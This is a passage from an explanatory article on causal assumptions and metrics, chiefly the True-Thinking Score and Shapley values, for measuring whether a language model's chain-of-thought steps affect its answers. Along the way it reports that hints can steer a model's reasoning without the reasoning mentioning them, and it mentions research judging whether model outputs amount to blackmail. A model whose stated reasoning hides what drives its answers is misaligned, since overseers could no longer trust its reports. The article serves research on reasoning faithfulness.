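In the logs, the model answers B in 84 percent of runs with the step and 46 percent of runs without it. This 38-point difference is almost twice the causal effect, even though the visible prefixes are identical.

Hints can influence a chain without appearing in it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a 14-billion-parameter model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first sentence, the first two, and so on into a prompt with no hint, and ran the model 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose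 gradually as they added sentences, so the hint had shaped many small choices along the way.

Hidden reasoning causes a similar problem. Some companies show users only a summary of the model's chain. The full chain produced both the summary and the answer, so h is incomplete, and editing the summary doesn't test the hidden steps. Some experimental models also pass vectors, not just tokens, from one stage of reasoning to the next, and these vectors can influence both the visible step and the answer. An ordinary transformer also stores intermediate results for the tokens it has read, but the text fully determines them, so they add no hidden cause as long as the program recomputes them after an edit.

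Comparing naturally occurring chains also breaks the equality, because the prefixes differ. Taking the difference within each prefix first makes it safe to pool chains. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, which had to decide whether to interview job applicants. They compared the probability of a yes just before and just after a sentence, then averaged over similar sentences from many chains. Sentences that called the applicant overqualified were among those that lowered this probability most. The average covers only the places where the model itself wrote such a sentence, so it is an average effect *on the treated*. Inserting the sentence elsewhere might have a different effect.

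### One version of the treatment

A potential outcome has a definite value only if the treatment is definite. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) write this assumption, called consistency, as Yᵢ = Yᵢ(Xᵢ). This means that the outcome observed after respondent i reads text Xᵢ is that respondent's potential outcome for exactly that text. For a model given an exact sequence of tokens, this is true almost by definition. But a study has to assume it when it groups different texts under one label, such as "perturbed".

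In the pens example, changing step 1 to "3 × 4 = 14" lowers the early-exit probability of 17 from 0.40 to 0.25. This effect of 0.15 measures how much the model depends on the number being right. Suppose deleting the step instead gives 0.36. That effect is 0.04, and it measures how much the model depends on having the step at all. If rewriting the step as "three boxes of four make 12" gives 0.41, the effect is −0.01, which measures how much the model depends on the wording. Zhao and colleagues change numbers in some steps and delete others, so a gap between the scores of calculations and verbal steps could come partly from the difference in treatment.

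Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) met the same problem in *RATE* when they measured how properties such as helpfulness affect the scores that reward models give to a language model's responses. They had a language model rewrite the responses. An instruction to make a response more helpful produces different rewrites from an instruction to make it more helpful by adding relevant information, so the two instructions are different treatments. Reber and colleagues consider some ambiguity unavoidable, and recommend reading the rewrites and adjusting the instruction until it has the intended effect.

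The same text can be a different treatment if it is split into different tokens. A model may have written "12" as two tokens, while the software that reloads the saved text encodes it as one. The "original" condition then no longer matches what the model generated. Saving the tokens themselves prevents this.

### No interference, and why the unit is a prefix

Consistency is half of the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, or SUTVA. The other half, no interference, requires that a unit's outcome depend only on its own treatment. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) writes this as Yᵢ(T) = Yᵢ(Tᵢ), where T lists all units' treatments and Tᵢ is unit i's treatment. In a drug trial, this means one patient's recovery doesn't depend on who else received the drug.

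If the units are the steps of a chain, the assumption is plainly false. Take the check at the end of the pens chain, "4 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 17", and suppose the model has to answer right after it. The numbers are invented again:

| Steps 1 and 2 | P(17) with correct check | P(17) with altered check | Effect of the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

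The effect of the check depends on how the researcher has treated the other steps. If each step can be original or altered, three steps give eight potential outcomes and n steps give 2ⁿ. The researcher can avoid this problem by defining the unit as a prefix together with one run from it. The treatment is the next step, the earlier steps describe the unit, and the later steps are consequences of the treatment. The no-interference assumption then requires only that one run doesn't affect another. This is very nearly true, although rounding errors can depend on which other requests a server is processing at the same time. The resulting differences are tiny but could matter for effects close to zero.

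Later steps can also undo a treatment. Macar and colleagues found that models often restate the content of a removed sentence, much as a patient in the placebo group might buy the drug. The effect of removing the sentence at that point is still well defined, but it isn't the effect of keeping its content out of the rest of the reasoning. To estimate that second effect, they intervene again whenever the content returns, and they count how many interventions it takes to get rid of it. Discarding the runs in which the content returns could bias the estimate, because its return is a consequence of the treatment and the remaining runs may have been heading for a different answer anyway.

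Egami and colleagues describe a form of interference that researchers create when they develop categories from a set of texts and then estimate effects on or of those categories in the same texts. In their example, four people each write a response under treatment or control. Under treatment, the first two would write about candidates' morals and the other two about polarization. Under control, the first two would write about taxes and the other two about immigration. If only the first two are treated, the researcher sees only morals and immigration, and a different assignment would have suggested other categories. Each person's coded response therefore depends on everyone's treatment. The same could happen to someone who reads a set of chains, comes up with types of step such as "plan" or "doubt", and measures their effects in those chains. Egami and colleagues suggest splitting the texts,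 by default in half, and using one part to develop the categories and the other, only once, to estimate the effects.

### An edit changes several properties at once

*Unconfoundedness*, or ignorability, requires the potential outcomes to be independent of which treatment a unit gets. This holds by design for the exact texts s and s′ when a researcher reruns a model from the same prefix with each. It would fail if the researcher chose runs based on their outcomes.

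But researchers usually want to know the effect of a general property, such as a correct number or an expression of doubt, rather than the effect of swapping two particular texts. Egami and colleagues address this problem in their work on text as a treatment, using candidate biographies in a survey as an example. Every biography is unique, so a researcher defines a function g that reduces each one to a property, such as whether it mentions military service. This requires a further assumption, called sufficiency, that texts with the same value of g produce the same average response. The assumption may fail if two biographies mention military service but only one adds that the candidate was dishonorably discharged.

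Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, show that assigning texts to readers at random isn't enough. In one of their examples, voters see randomly assigned campaign advertisements. Some are negative, and some focus on policy. Negativity lowers turnout by 5 percentage points in one of the two kinds of advertisement (with or without a policy focus) and by 11 in the other. Each kind makes up half of the total, so the average effect is −0.08. But three quarters of the negative advertisements are of the first kind, compared with a third of the others. A comparison of average turnout gives

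(0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.39) − (1/3 × 0.40 + 2/3 × 0.50) ≈ −0.107

More voters wouldn't remove the error, because it comes from how the texts are written. The comparison is valid if the unmeasured property is independent of the measured one or doesn't affect the outcome.

Changing "12" to "14" in the reasoning step "3 × 4 = 12" changes the value of the number, the truth of the equation, its agreement with the question and how surprising the text is. Imai and Nakamura call the assumption that one can change the property of interest without changing the others *separability*. It fails here because, with 3 × 4 fixed on the left side, any change to the number on the right makes the equation false. The best a researcher can do is define the treatment as "replace a correct number with a wrong one" and accept that its effect combines the effects of changing the number and making the equation false.

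The effect of surprise is easier to separate from the effect of the error. A researcher could add an edit that is equally unusual but harmless, such as writing the product as "12.0". If this lowers the probability of the answer as much as "14" does, the error itself probably contributes little. Fong and Grimmer recommend using many different texts for each condition, so that accidental properties vary and researchers can adjust for them. Of the 29 survey experiments they reviewed in two political science journals, 97 percent used a single text per condition. Fong and Grimmer also point out that every possible confounder of this kind is in the text, where researchers can read and measure it.

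A language model asked to change one concept in a step may change others as well because, as Imai and Nakamura note, it has learned which concepts go together. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always fixes typos, whatever it has been asked to change, so they rewrite twice. Suppose a step expresses doubt, and the model's final answer is correct in 50 percent of runs. With a rewrite that removes the doubt, the answer is correct in 64 percent, and with a second rewrite that puts the doubt back, 58 percent. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that doubt lowers accuracy by 14 points. Comparing the two rewrites, which have both had their typos fixed, gives an estimate of 6 points.

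The double rewrite method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, and that these simply add to the effect of interest. Reber and colleagues prove that its estimates of effects on reward scores are unbiased under those conditions. Additivity is harder to justify for the probability of an answer, which can't go above 1, so for reasoning steps the double rewrite is better as a check than as a correction.

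### Could the model have written the altered step?

Egami and colleagues define *overlap*, or positivity, as the requirement that every treatment has a probability above zero. A researcher who inserts steps meets this requirement because the coin flip or the schedule of runs gives each version a chance. But the equality between observing a step and inserting it also requires P(s′ | h) to be above zero, because otherwise there are no natural runs with s′ for comparison.

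In principle the network gives every token some probability, but many sampling programs discard unlikely tokens. One common rule, top-p, keeps tokens in order of likelihood until their total probability reaches a threshold, which Macar and colleagues set to 0.95. If the network gives "12" a probability of 0.97 after "3 × 4 =", this rule leaves "12" as the only option, so the model can never write "14" there. The network can still continue from an inserted "14", so P(Y | h, do(s′)) exists, but it describes a situation that the model doesn't reach on its own.

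The requirement that the model have some chance of writing the altered step is also easy to meet. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about one in a million, and most ordinary sentences are this unlikely. A more useful check is to compare the token probabilities in the altered step with those in the model's own steps, and to look for a single token that is far less likely than the rest. Macar and colleagues call an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written it at that point and *off-policy* if not, and they found that the two kinds can have very different effects.

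### Leaving everything else as it was

*Modularity* is the assumption that an intervention replaces one function and leaves the others unchanged. This is often doubtful in a society or a human body, but a language model with fixed weights satisfies it almost perfectly, because the same network processes the text after the original step and after the altered one. If the altered step is "3 × 4 = 14" and the model then corrects it, the same function is responding to a different input, so the correction is part of the effect.

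The software around the model is a more likely source of failures. A program might change the text but keep the intermediate results the network stored for the old text, so the model still has access to the original step. If an agent's step sends 3 × 4 to a calculator, and a researcher changes the request to 3 × 5 without running the calculator again, the old result of 12 remains and contradicts the request. Or the researcher might paste the altered reasoning into the user's message, so that the model treats it as someone else's claim. A simple test is to send the unaltered step through the whole editing procedure, since any difference from untouched runs then comes from the procedure.

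The measured outcome also has to be the one the researcher cares about. After "12 + 5 = 17", for example, a model might respond to an early-exit cue by repeating the last number it saw. It would do the same after "12 + 5 = 19", so the step would seem to have a large effect, even if the model would have corrected the error if allowed to continue.

An error in the probe is fairly harmless when it is equally common in both conditions. A probe that misses the model's intended answer in 10 percent of runs in both conditions shrinks the measured effect by a tenth. But a miss rate of 5 percent with the original step and 25 percent with the altered one can produce an effect of 0.20 where there is none. Researchers can test for this by trying several cues, and by checking that the probe gives the model's real final answer when placed at the end of a full chain. Outcomes that need judgment carry a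 similar risk. Macar and colleagues, for example, had a language model decide whether a response amounted to blackmail. A judge that also sees the edited reasoning could react to the edit itself.

### An effect that consists of the model's own ratings

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT*, state three of these assumptions explicitly for a quantity they call the CoT Average Causal Effect. They model each step as a function of the question, the instruction and its "parents", which are the earlier steps it depends on. In simplified notation, with Q for the question and instruction and p for the parents, the part of the effect that concerns the answer a is

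E[a | Q, do(p)] − E[a | Q, p]

A second part has the same form, with the next step in place of the answer. The total is a weighted sum of the two parts.

This formula compares setting p by intervention with observing the same p. If p contains all the relevant earlier text, the two terms are equal, as shown above, so the result is zero no matter how much the model relies on those steps. If p leaves out something relevant, the formula measures the resulting confounding. Measuring a causal effect requires comparing two different versions of the treatment, such as "3 × 4 = 12" and "3 × 4 = 14".

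Taken literally, the assumptions have similar problems. In Fu and colleagues' version of SUTVA, the distributions of the answer and the next step are "independent of the interventions", which would mean that no intervention has any effect. The usual version is that a unit's outcome doesn't depend on *other* units' treatments. They add that the intervention modifies the model's function, which modularity rules out. Their unconfoundedness assumption makes the intervention independent of the actual answer and step, given the question and instruction, whereas the standard assumption concerns potential outcomes. The difference is important because if the treatment is independent of the actual outcome, the outcome has the same distribution under every treatment.

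Their overlap assumption is that the probability of do(p) lies strictly between 0 and 1. In Pearl's notation, do(p) is an operation and has no probability, so they presumably mean the probability that the model writes p. If the model always picks the most probable token, that probability is either 0 or 1, and the assumption fails. Researchers who insert the steps themselves don't need this assumption.

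These may be slips in wording, but the estimates don't come from interventions either. Fu and colleagues prompt a language model to rate, out of 100, the impact of the earlier steps on answering the question or on producing the next step, without changing any steps or rerunning the reasoning. The ratings may well reflect how relevant a step looks to a reader, and they can be useful. When Fu and colleagues had models repair low-scoring steps, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on a set of Olympiad problems was 0.634, compared with 0.197 with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. But a good error detector would produce the same improvement, so this doesn't show that the ratings measure causal effects. One could test that by altering steps and checking whether the answer changes more when the altered step has a high rating.

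### Perturbations as instruments

*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) does change the text, but it measures a different outcome, namely whether the later part of a chain follows from the earlier part. A language model can judge this, but its judgments tend to favor its own writing and to be influenced by familiar wording. *FACT-E* treats this bias as an unobserved confounder and uses perturbations as an *instrumental variable* to deal with it.

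An instrument is something that changes the treatment, is unrelated to the confounders, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Suppose a lottery for places in a job-training program raises participation from 20 to 60 percent and employment by 4 percentage points. If the lottery affects employment only through training, the effect of training on those who train because they won is 0.04 / 0.40, or 10 percentage points, even though motivated people are more likely to enroll. Imai and Nakamura use an instrument to study survey respondents who interpret a text differently. They use what the text says about military service as the instrument for what each respondent thinks it says.

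FACT-E splits a chain after step i and has the model write a second, deliberately flawed continuation from the same prefix. The flaw can be a wrong operation, a swapped concept, a faulty generalization, a scrambled order or a contradiction. In one example, a right triangle has sin D = 0.7 and a side of length 7 opposite D. The original continuation correctly finds a side of √51, and the flawed one uses the wrong side as the hypotenuse and gets 10. The model then judges which continuation is better. The chain's faithfulness score is the share of comparisons in which the model prefers the original, over all split points and types of flaw. A chain of four steps has three split points, so five types of flaw give 15 comparisons, and if the model prefers the original in 12 of them, the score is 0.8.

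Sun and colleagues ran a paired experiment, which isn't an instrumental-variable estimate in the usual sense. They state that the perturbation influences both the pair of text segments and the judgment, whereas an instrument must affect the outcome only through the treatment. They also don't divide the effect on the outcome by the effect on the treatment, as one does in the lottery example. The pairing is still sensible because the same model wrote both continuations from the same prefix, so a general preference for its own writing should cancel out. It may not cancel completely, because a continuation written to contain a flaw can also sound less natural.

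A treatment effect is zero when there is no effect, but this score is 0.5 when the judge can't tell the continuations apart and picks at random. Since the outcome is a preference, the score can also be low for a step that has no effect on the answer, or high for one that the model ignores. In one example, a chain about a power of 1 mentions the irrelevant fact that any number to the power of 0 is 1. The chain reaches the correct answer and gets 0.596 on an overall score that combines faithfulness with the model's confidence that the chain leads to the right answer. Choosing between candidate chains by this overall score raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 78.7 to 86.6 percent. This is good evidence that the score picks out better reasoning, which is a different property from having an effect on the answer.

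### The assumptions and how to check them

| Assumption | Status when rerunning a model from a saved prefix | Practical check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prefix contains every shared cause of step and answer | True for a stateless model with its full text; false with hidden prompts, hidden reasoning or hidden state | Save the complete input, including the system prompt |
| Consistency | True for exact tokens; doubtful for labels such as "perturbed" | Fix the editing rule in advance and report each type of edit separately |
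| No interference | False between steps, nearly true between runs | Use the prefix as the unit; repeat identical runs to see how much results vary |
| Unconfoundedness, for two exact texts | True by design | Give both versions the same number of runs and keep all of them |
| Unconfoundedness, for a property of a step | Usually doubtful, because an edit changes several properties | Use many different edits, add harmless but unusual ones, or rewrite twice |
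| Overlap | True for assignment; often false for what the model would write itself | Compare token probabilities in the altered step with those in the model's own steps |
| Modularity | True for the network; the surrounding software can break it | Send the unaltered step through the editing procedure |
| Valid outcome probe | Depends on the cue or the judge | Try several cues; test the probe at the end of full chains; hide the edited reasoning from judges |

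## The True-Thinking Score: testing a step in two contexts

Altering the check at the end of the pens chain hardly changes the answer when steps 1 and 2 are correct. That alone doesn't show whether the model ignores the check or uses it but can also get the answer from the context.

Gao (2023), in *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, found this problem with GPT-4. Gao took chains that had led to correct answers on school-level word problems, changed one number in each by up to 3, and had the model write the rest again. The answer was still correct in 68 percent of cases. On problems GPT-4 couldn't solve without a chain, its accuracy after the change was still 65 percent. GPT-4 may have detected some of the errors. But Gao points out that a model can look up a value in several places and use the most common one. Changing any single copy then has little effect, even though the model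 uses all of them.

### "And" steps and "or" steps

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a step can contribute. In an "and" case, the model needs both the step and its context. In one of their examples, the task is to find the distance between the centers of the circumscribed and inscribed circles of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. The context gives the two radii, R = 65/8 and r = 4, and the step gives Euler's formula for the squared distance, R(R − 2r). Together they give a distance of √65/8, or about 1.0. Changing only the radii, to 35/4 and 2, gives about 6.4, and changing only the formula, to R(R − 3r), gives a negative squared distance.

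In an "or" case, either the step or the context is enough for the model to reach the answer. For example, a model might find the distance between the two centers with Euler's formula and then check it by working out their coordinates. If a researcher alters only the check, the model can still take the answer from the formula.

The same problem comes up in research on neural network internals. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses experiments that copy activations from one run of a network into another. *Noising* puts activations from a run on a corrupted prompt into a run on a clean one, and shows which parts the network needs to maintain its behavior. *Denoising* does the reverse and shows which parts are enough to restore it. If a component works only when both A and B are intact, noising either one breaks it, but denoising either one alone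 does not restore it. If either A or B is enough, noising one has no effect and denoising one restores the behavior.

Noising is the more common method, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) concludes that methods based on it can't fully recover "or" relationships. But the redundancy in these relationships is often only partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70 percent of a lost component's effect, so the other 30 percent could still be measured.

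### Four probabilities for one step

The True-Thinking Score (TTS) combines the two kinds of test for a piece of text. Let X be 1 for the original step and 0 for the perturbed one. Let C be 1 for the intact context and 0 for a context in which the researcher has changed the numbers in all earlier steps. After each combination, the model has to answer at once, and S_x(c) is the probability of the reference answer:

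S_x(c) = P(Y = 1 | C = c, do(X = x))

ATE(1) = S₁(1) − S₀(1)

ATE(0) = S₁(0) − S₀(0)

TTS = (|ATE(1)| + |ATE(0)|) / 2

Zhao and colleagues call ATE(1) a necessity test because it shows whether the model needs the step when the context is intact. They call ATE(0) a sufficiency test because it shows whether the step can lead to the answer with little help from the context. Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are different quantities. *True-Thinking Score (TTS)*, a software recipe from the AI company Thinking Machines, computes the score for three other models.

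Here are the scores for the pens example, with a new set of invented probabilities for steps 2 and 3:

| Step | S₁(1) | S₀(1) | S₁(0) | S₀(0) | ATE(1) | ATE(0) | TTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. 3 × 4 = 12 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2. 12 + 5 = 17 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 3. Check: 4 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 17 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

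As before, the check matters mainly when steps 1 and 2 contain errors. It would rank last of the three steps if they were tested only in the intact context, but its TTS is more than twice that of step 1.

Step 1 has no context to perturb, so its two tests are the same. A later step's two tests are also the same if the earlier steps contain no numbers, because Zhao and colleagues perturb a context only by changing its numbers. The sufficiency test may therefore add little on questions about everyday knowledge, which are part of their data.

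The researchers make small changes to the numbers in a step, which leave its length, wording and logic nearly the same, so a change in the model's confidence should come from how it treats the content. They use early exit because a model that rewrites the later steps may correct the error, so an unchanged answer wouldn't show that it ignored the step. They perturb the context to weaken the other ways the model could reach the answer. They measure the probability of the reference answer instead of recording whether the model gives it. Their models always pick the most probable token, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 would normally leave the answer unchanged.

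The formula for S_x(c) has a do-operator for the step but not for the context, as if the researcher had waited for runs in which the context happened to be wrong. In fact the researcher sets both, so a more exact version is

S_x(c) = P(Y = 1 | do(C = c), do(X = x))

The two expressions have the same value for any exact text the model could have written. But a model would rarely write a context in which every number is slightly off. After "3 × 4 = 14", it would also be more likely to write "14 + 5 = 19" than "12 + 5 = 17". S₁(0) therefore measures how the model responds to a text that contradicts itself. A reader of Gao's post suggested that a model might treat a wrong number as a typo and continue with the number it would have written. If so, changing the numbers would disable the context less than the researcher intends, and an "or" step could still get a low score.

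### Why a pure "and" step scores only 0.5

In the ideal cases, every probability is 0 or 1:

| What the answer depends on | S₁(1) | S₀(1) | S₁(0) | S₀(0) | ATE(1) | ATE(0) | TTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step and context | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Step or context | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Step alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Context alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
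| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pure "and" step affects the answer only in an intact context, and a pure "or" step only in a perturbed one, so each scores 0.5. A step can therefore be indispensable in the chain the model wrote and still get only half the maximum score.

A TTS above 0.7 means that the absolute effects add up to more than 1.4. Neither can be larger than 1, so both must be larger than 0.4. This rules out pure "and" and "or" steps, leaving only steps that have a large effect in both contexts. Zhao and colleagues report that 2.3 percent of steps score above 0.7 for one model on a set of competition problems. They describe this as the share of steps that causally drive the prediction, but it is better read as the share that nearly settle the answer whatever the context contains. Euler's formula in their own example would not score above 0.7 if it behaved like a pure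 "and" step.

The threshold for a decorative step, 0.005, is strict in the other direction. The two absolute effects can add up to at most 0.01, so a step must have almost no effect in both tests. This is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the step than a low ATE(1) alone. But the perturbations leave the question unchanged. If the model can solve the problem from the question alone, all four probabilities can be close to 1, which gives every step a score near zero. The sufficiency test can also detect a positive effect of at most 1 − S₀(0), so S₀(0) is worth reporting next to the score. If S₀(0) is 0.95, for example, the test can't detect a positive effect larger than 0.05.

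Zhao and colleagues tested whether the second context is worth including. They used high-scoring steps to find a direction in the network's activations that makes the model use or ignore a step. When they selected the steps by ATE(1) alone, the direction changed the model's answer on a set of math problems in 10 percent of cases in one test and 41.6 percent in another. When they used the full TTS instead, these shares rose to 38 and 62.5 percent.

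This suggests that the second context provides useful information, but not necessarily because it picks up "or" steps. In the main experiments, a step counted as an example of true thinking only if its TTS was at least 0.9, which requires an absolute effect of at least 0.8 in each context. If the comparison used the same threshold, the full score excluded pure "or" steps, and its advantage may come from also excluding pure "and" steps.

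### The two tests as a factorial experiment

The four conditions form a two-by-two factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two factors. In the notation of *Causal inference from treatment-control studies having an additional factor* (2022), each unit in such an experiment has four potential outcomes instead of two. ATE(1) and ATE(0) are conditional main effects, the term *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) uses for the effects of one factor with the other held fixed.

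*Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) defines a factorial effect as the average of one half of the potential outcomes minus the average of the other half. For the main effect of the step, M, the halves are the two conditions with the original step and the two with the perturbed one. For the interaction, I, one half consists of the conditions in which the step and the context are both intact or both perturbed:

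M = [S₁(1) + S₁(0)]/2 − [S₀(1) + S₀(0)]/2 = [ATE(1) + ATE(0)]/2

I = [S₁(1) + S₀(0)]/2 − [S₀(1) + S₁(0)]/2 = [ATE(1) − ATE(0)]/2

A pure "and" step and a pure "or" step both have a main effect of 0.5, but the interaction is +0.5 for the "and" step and −0.5 for the "or" step. In the pens example, step 2 has an interaction of +0.11, so its effect depends little on the context. Step 3 is mostly an "or" step, because its interaction of −0.31 is almost as large in magnitude as its main effect of 0.34. TTS leaves out the interaction, although it can be calculated from the same four probabilities.

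TTS equals the larger of |M| and |I|. When ATE(1) and ATE(0) have the same sign, the sum of their absolute values equals the absolute value of their sum, so TTS = |M|. When their signs differ, the sum of their absolute values equals the absolute value of their difference, so TTS = |I|.

An expression of doubt could plausibly have effects with opposite signs in the two contexts. Imagine that after step 2 the model writes "Wait, I should double-check that" and then has to answer immediately. The sentence contains no numbers, so the comparison condition leaves it out. If the context is correct, the doubt might lower the probability of 17 from 0.97 to 0.82. If both earlier steps contain errors, it might raise the probability from 0.05 to 0.30, because the model relies less on those steps. The effects are −0.15 and +0.25, so the TTS is 0.20 while the main effect is 0.05.

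A step that raises the probability by 0.20 in both contexts also has a TTS of 0.20, as does one that lowers it by 0.20 in both. Zhao and colleagues take absolute values because they want to know how much the model uses a step, not whether the step helps. A score of 0.20 for the expression of doubt makes sense for that purpose, since the model clearly responds to it. Someone who wants to know which steps to remove or encourage also needs the signs of the changes.

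Absolute values also prevent small random changes from canceling out. Suppose a step's exact numbers don't matter, but replacing them shifts the probability by 0.01, up or down with equal chance. The average effect over many replacements is zero, but each measurement gives a TTS of 0.01, twice the threshold for a decorative step. This error makes fewer steps look decorative by raising their scores, so it can't explain why so many steps have low scores.

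### The disadvantage of early steps

Step 1 of the pens chain has a TTS of 0.15 but a total effect of 0.39. The TTS is lower because it relies on early-exit answers, so it doesn't measure what a step contributes to later reasoning.

TTS also can't exceed p, the highest of the four early-exit probabilities, because |ATE(1)| and |ATE(0)| are each the difference between two of those probabilities and so are at most p. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the competitions Zhao and colleagues use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that has only just set up its equations might give its eventual answer a probability of 0.004. Every step up to that point then scores below 0.005 and counts as decorative, even if the model needed the equations to reach its answer.

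The sufficiency test can also favor late steps. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that restoring one component late in a network can restore a behavior by itself, because its activations already reflect everything before it in the clean run. Similarly, the model wrote "12 + 5 = 17" after an intact step 1, so pasting this sentence after "3 × 4 = 14" also restores the 12. A sentence like "So the answer is 17" restores the result of the whole chain, so it may score close to 1 even though it only repeats a number.

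Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average. Models may depend more on their later steps, but the limit on early scores and the content carried over into late steps would also produce this pattern. A fairer comparison would match steps with similar early-exit probabilities.

### Averaging over all subsets of steps

TTS uses two contexts, one with all earlier steps intact and one with all of them perturbed. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, also take into account the contexts in which only some of the earlier steps are intact.

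*Compositional RL* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide credit among language models that work as a team. It describes the calculation as assembling the team one member at a time. A member's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. This is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the full team's value, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and a member's share in a combination of games is the sum of its shares in the separate games.

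In a reasoning chain, a perturbed step "joins" when the researcher restores its original wording. If the whole context counts as a single member, the step can join either before the context, adding ATE(0), or after it, adding ATE(1). The step's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, which is its main effect M. When both effects have the same sign, the absolute value of this Shapley value equals TTS.

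The results can differ once each step is a member of its own. In the following table, all three steps of the pens chain are present, some intact and some altered, and the model answers after the third (the numbers are invented):

| Intact steps | P(17) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.90 |
| All | 0.98 |

Restoring step 3 adds 0.65 if it comes first, 0.60 if only step 1 is already intact, 0.44 if only step 2 is, and 0.03 if both are. In a random order of the three steps, step 3 comes first with probability 1/3, second after step 1 with probability 1/6, second after step 2 with probability 1/6, and last with probability 1/3. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.65/3 + 0.60/6 + 0.44/6 + 0.03/3 = 0.40.

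The same calculation gives 0.15 for step 1 and 0.38 for step 2. The three Shapley values add up to 0.93, the difference between the answer's probability with all steps intact and with none intact. The TTS values add up to 1.15, which has no particular meaning. Step 2 no longer has the highest value. Its TTS of 0.66 measures its effect on an answer given before the check exists, whereas its Shapley value measures its effect on an answer given at the end, when the check can take its place.

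The two-context test can also miss a contribution completely. Suppose a model finds a value in three places and uses it only if at least two of them agree, and the step being tested is the third copy. In the intact context, the first two copies agree, so altering the third doesn't change the answer. In the perturbed context, the first two have both been altered, and the third can't form a majority alone. Both effects are zero, so the TTS is zero too. The third copy matters only when exactly one of the other two is intact, which isn't the case in either context. Its Shapley value is 1/3, the share Gao mentions for such a vote.

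Gao calculated Shapley values for single numbers in a chain instead of whole steps. The outcome was the log probability of each later number, and the altered versions replaced numbers with blanks. Gao set negative values to zero, admitting that this was "somewhat unprincipled", and scaled the rest to add up to 1. In one example chain, the credit was spread more widely for more capable models. On average, it was equivalent to an even split among 2.2 numbers for an early GPT-3 model, 2.6 for GPT-3.5 and 3.1 for GPT-4. One chain is weak evidence, but the trend is consistent with stronger models depending less on any one number.

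*SalaMAnder* (2025) applies Shapley values to the mathematical expressions in a chain of thought. It justifies this partly by arguing that different expressions seldom duplicate each other. That claim is doubtful for long chains in which a model checks its own results, although Shapley values don't require the parts to be independent.

Gao's approach varies the order in which steps are restored but keeps each step in its place in the text. This weakens one reader's objection that Shapley values assume a team can form in any order, while the order of a text matters. But many of the resulting combinations contain contradictions, such as a correct sum after a wrong product, and the Shapley value gives these combinations weight too.

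*SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens if only the original order is allowed. The average over orders then has a single term, and a step's credit is the value of the chain through that step minus its value just before. In the pens example, the probability of 17 is 0.97 after step 2 and 0.98 after step 3, so the check gets 0.01. This brings back the problem that the second context was meant to solve. To avoid it, *SPRM* trains a separate model to predict from a chain whether its answer is correct, then divides that prediction among the steps using a continuous version of the Shapley value. The resulting credits describe what the predictor responds to, which may differ from what the original language model used.

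Full Shapley values also require too much computation for long chains. A chain of 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, more than 10³⁰, which is why Gao considered only numbers. TTS requires 398 probabilities for the same chain, two for the first step and four for each of the others. Zhao and colleagues still describe it as computationally demanding. They also call it approximate and "greedy", and say that it may miss causal pathways and doesn't reconstruct the full graph of how steps depend on each other. They present it as a way to find representative examples of steps that a model uses and steps that it ignores, not as a definitive verdict on each step.

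## Running the measurement and reading its results

To compute a TTS, a researcher generates a chain, splits it into steps, alters the step and its context, appends a cue for the answer, and records the probability of the reference answer in each of the four conditions. Nearly every stage involves choices, and Thinking Machines made several of them differently from Zhao and colleagues when it rebuilt the procedure for its Tinker Cookbook, a collection of worked examples for its Tinker model-training service. Comparing the two versions gives some idea of how much the results depend on these choices.

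### Generating and splitting the chain

Zhao and colleagues always take the most probable token, so that others can reproduce the chain, and let each model generate up to its maximum length, so that chains can finish. The Tinker recipe stops by default after 4,096 tokens. A chain that hits this limit has no final answer, so its reference answer can only be a guess the model makes when the cue forces it to answer. The limit probably partly explains why three recent models solved only 58 to 70 percent of a set of competition problems in the recipe's results.

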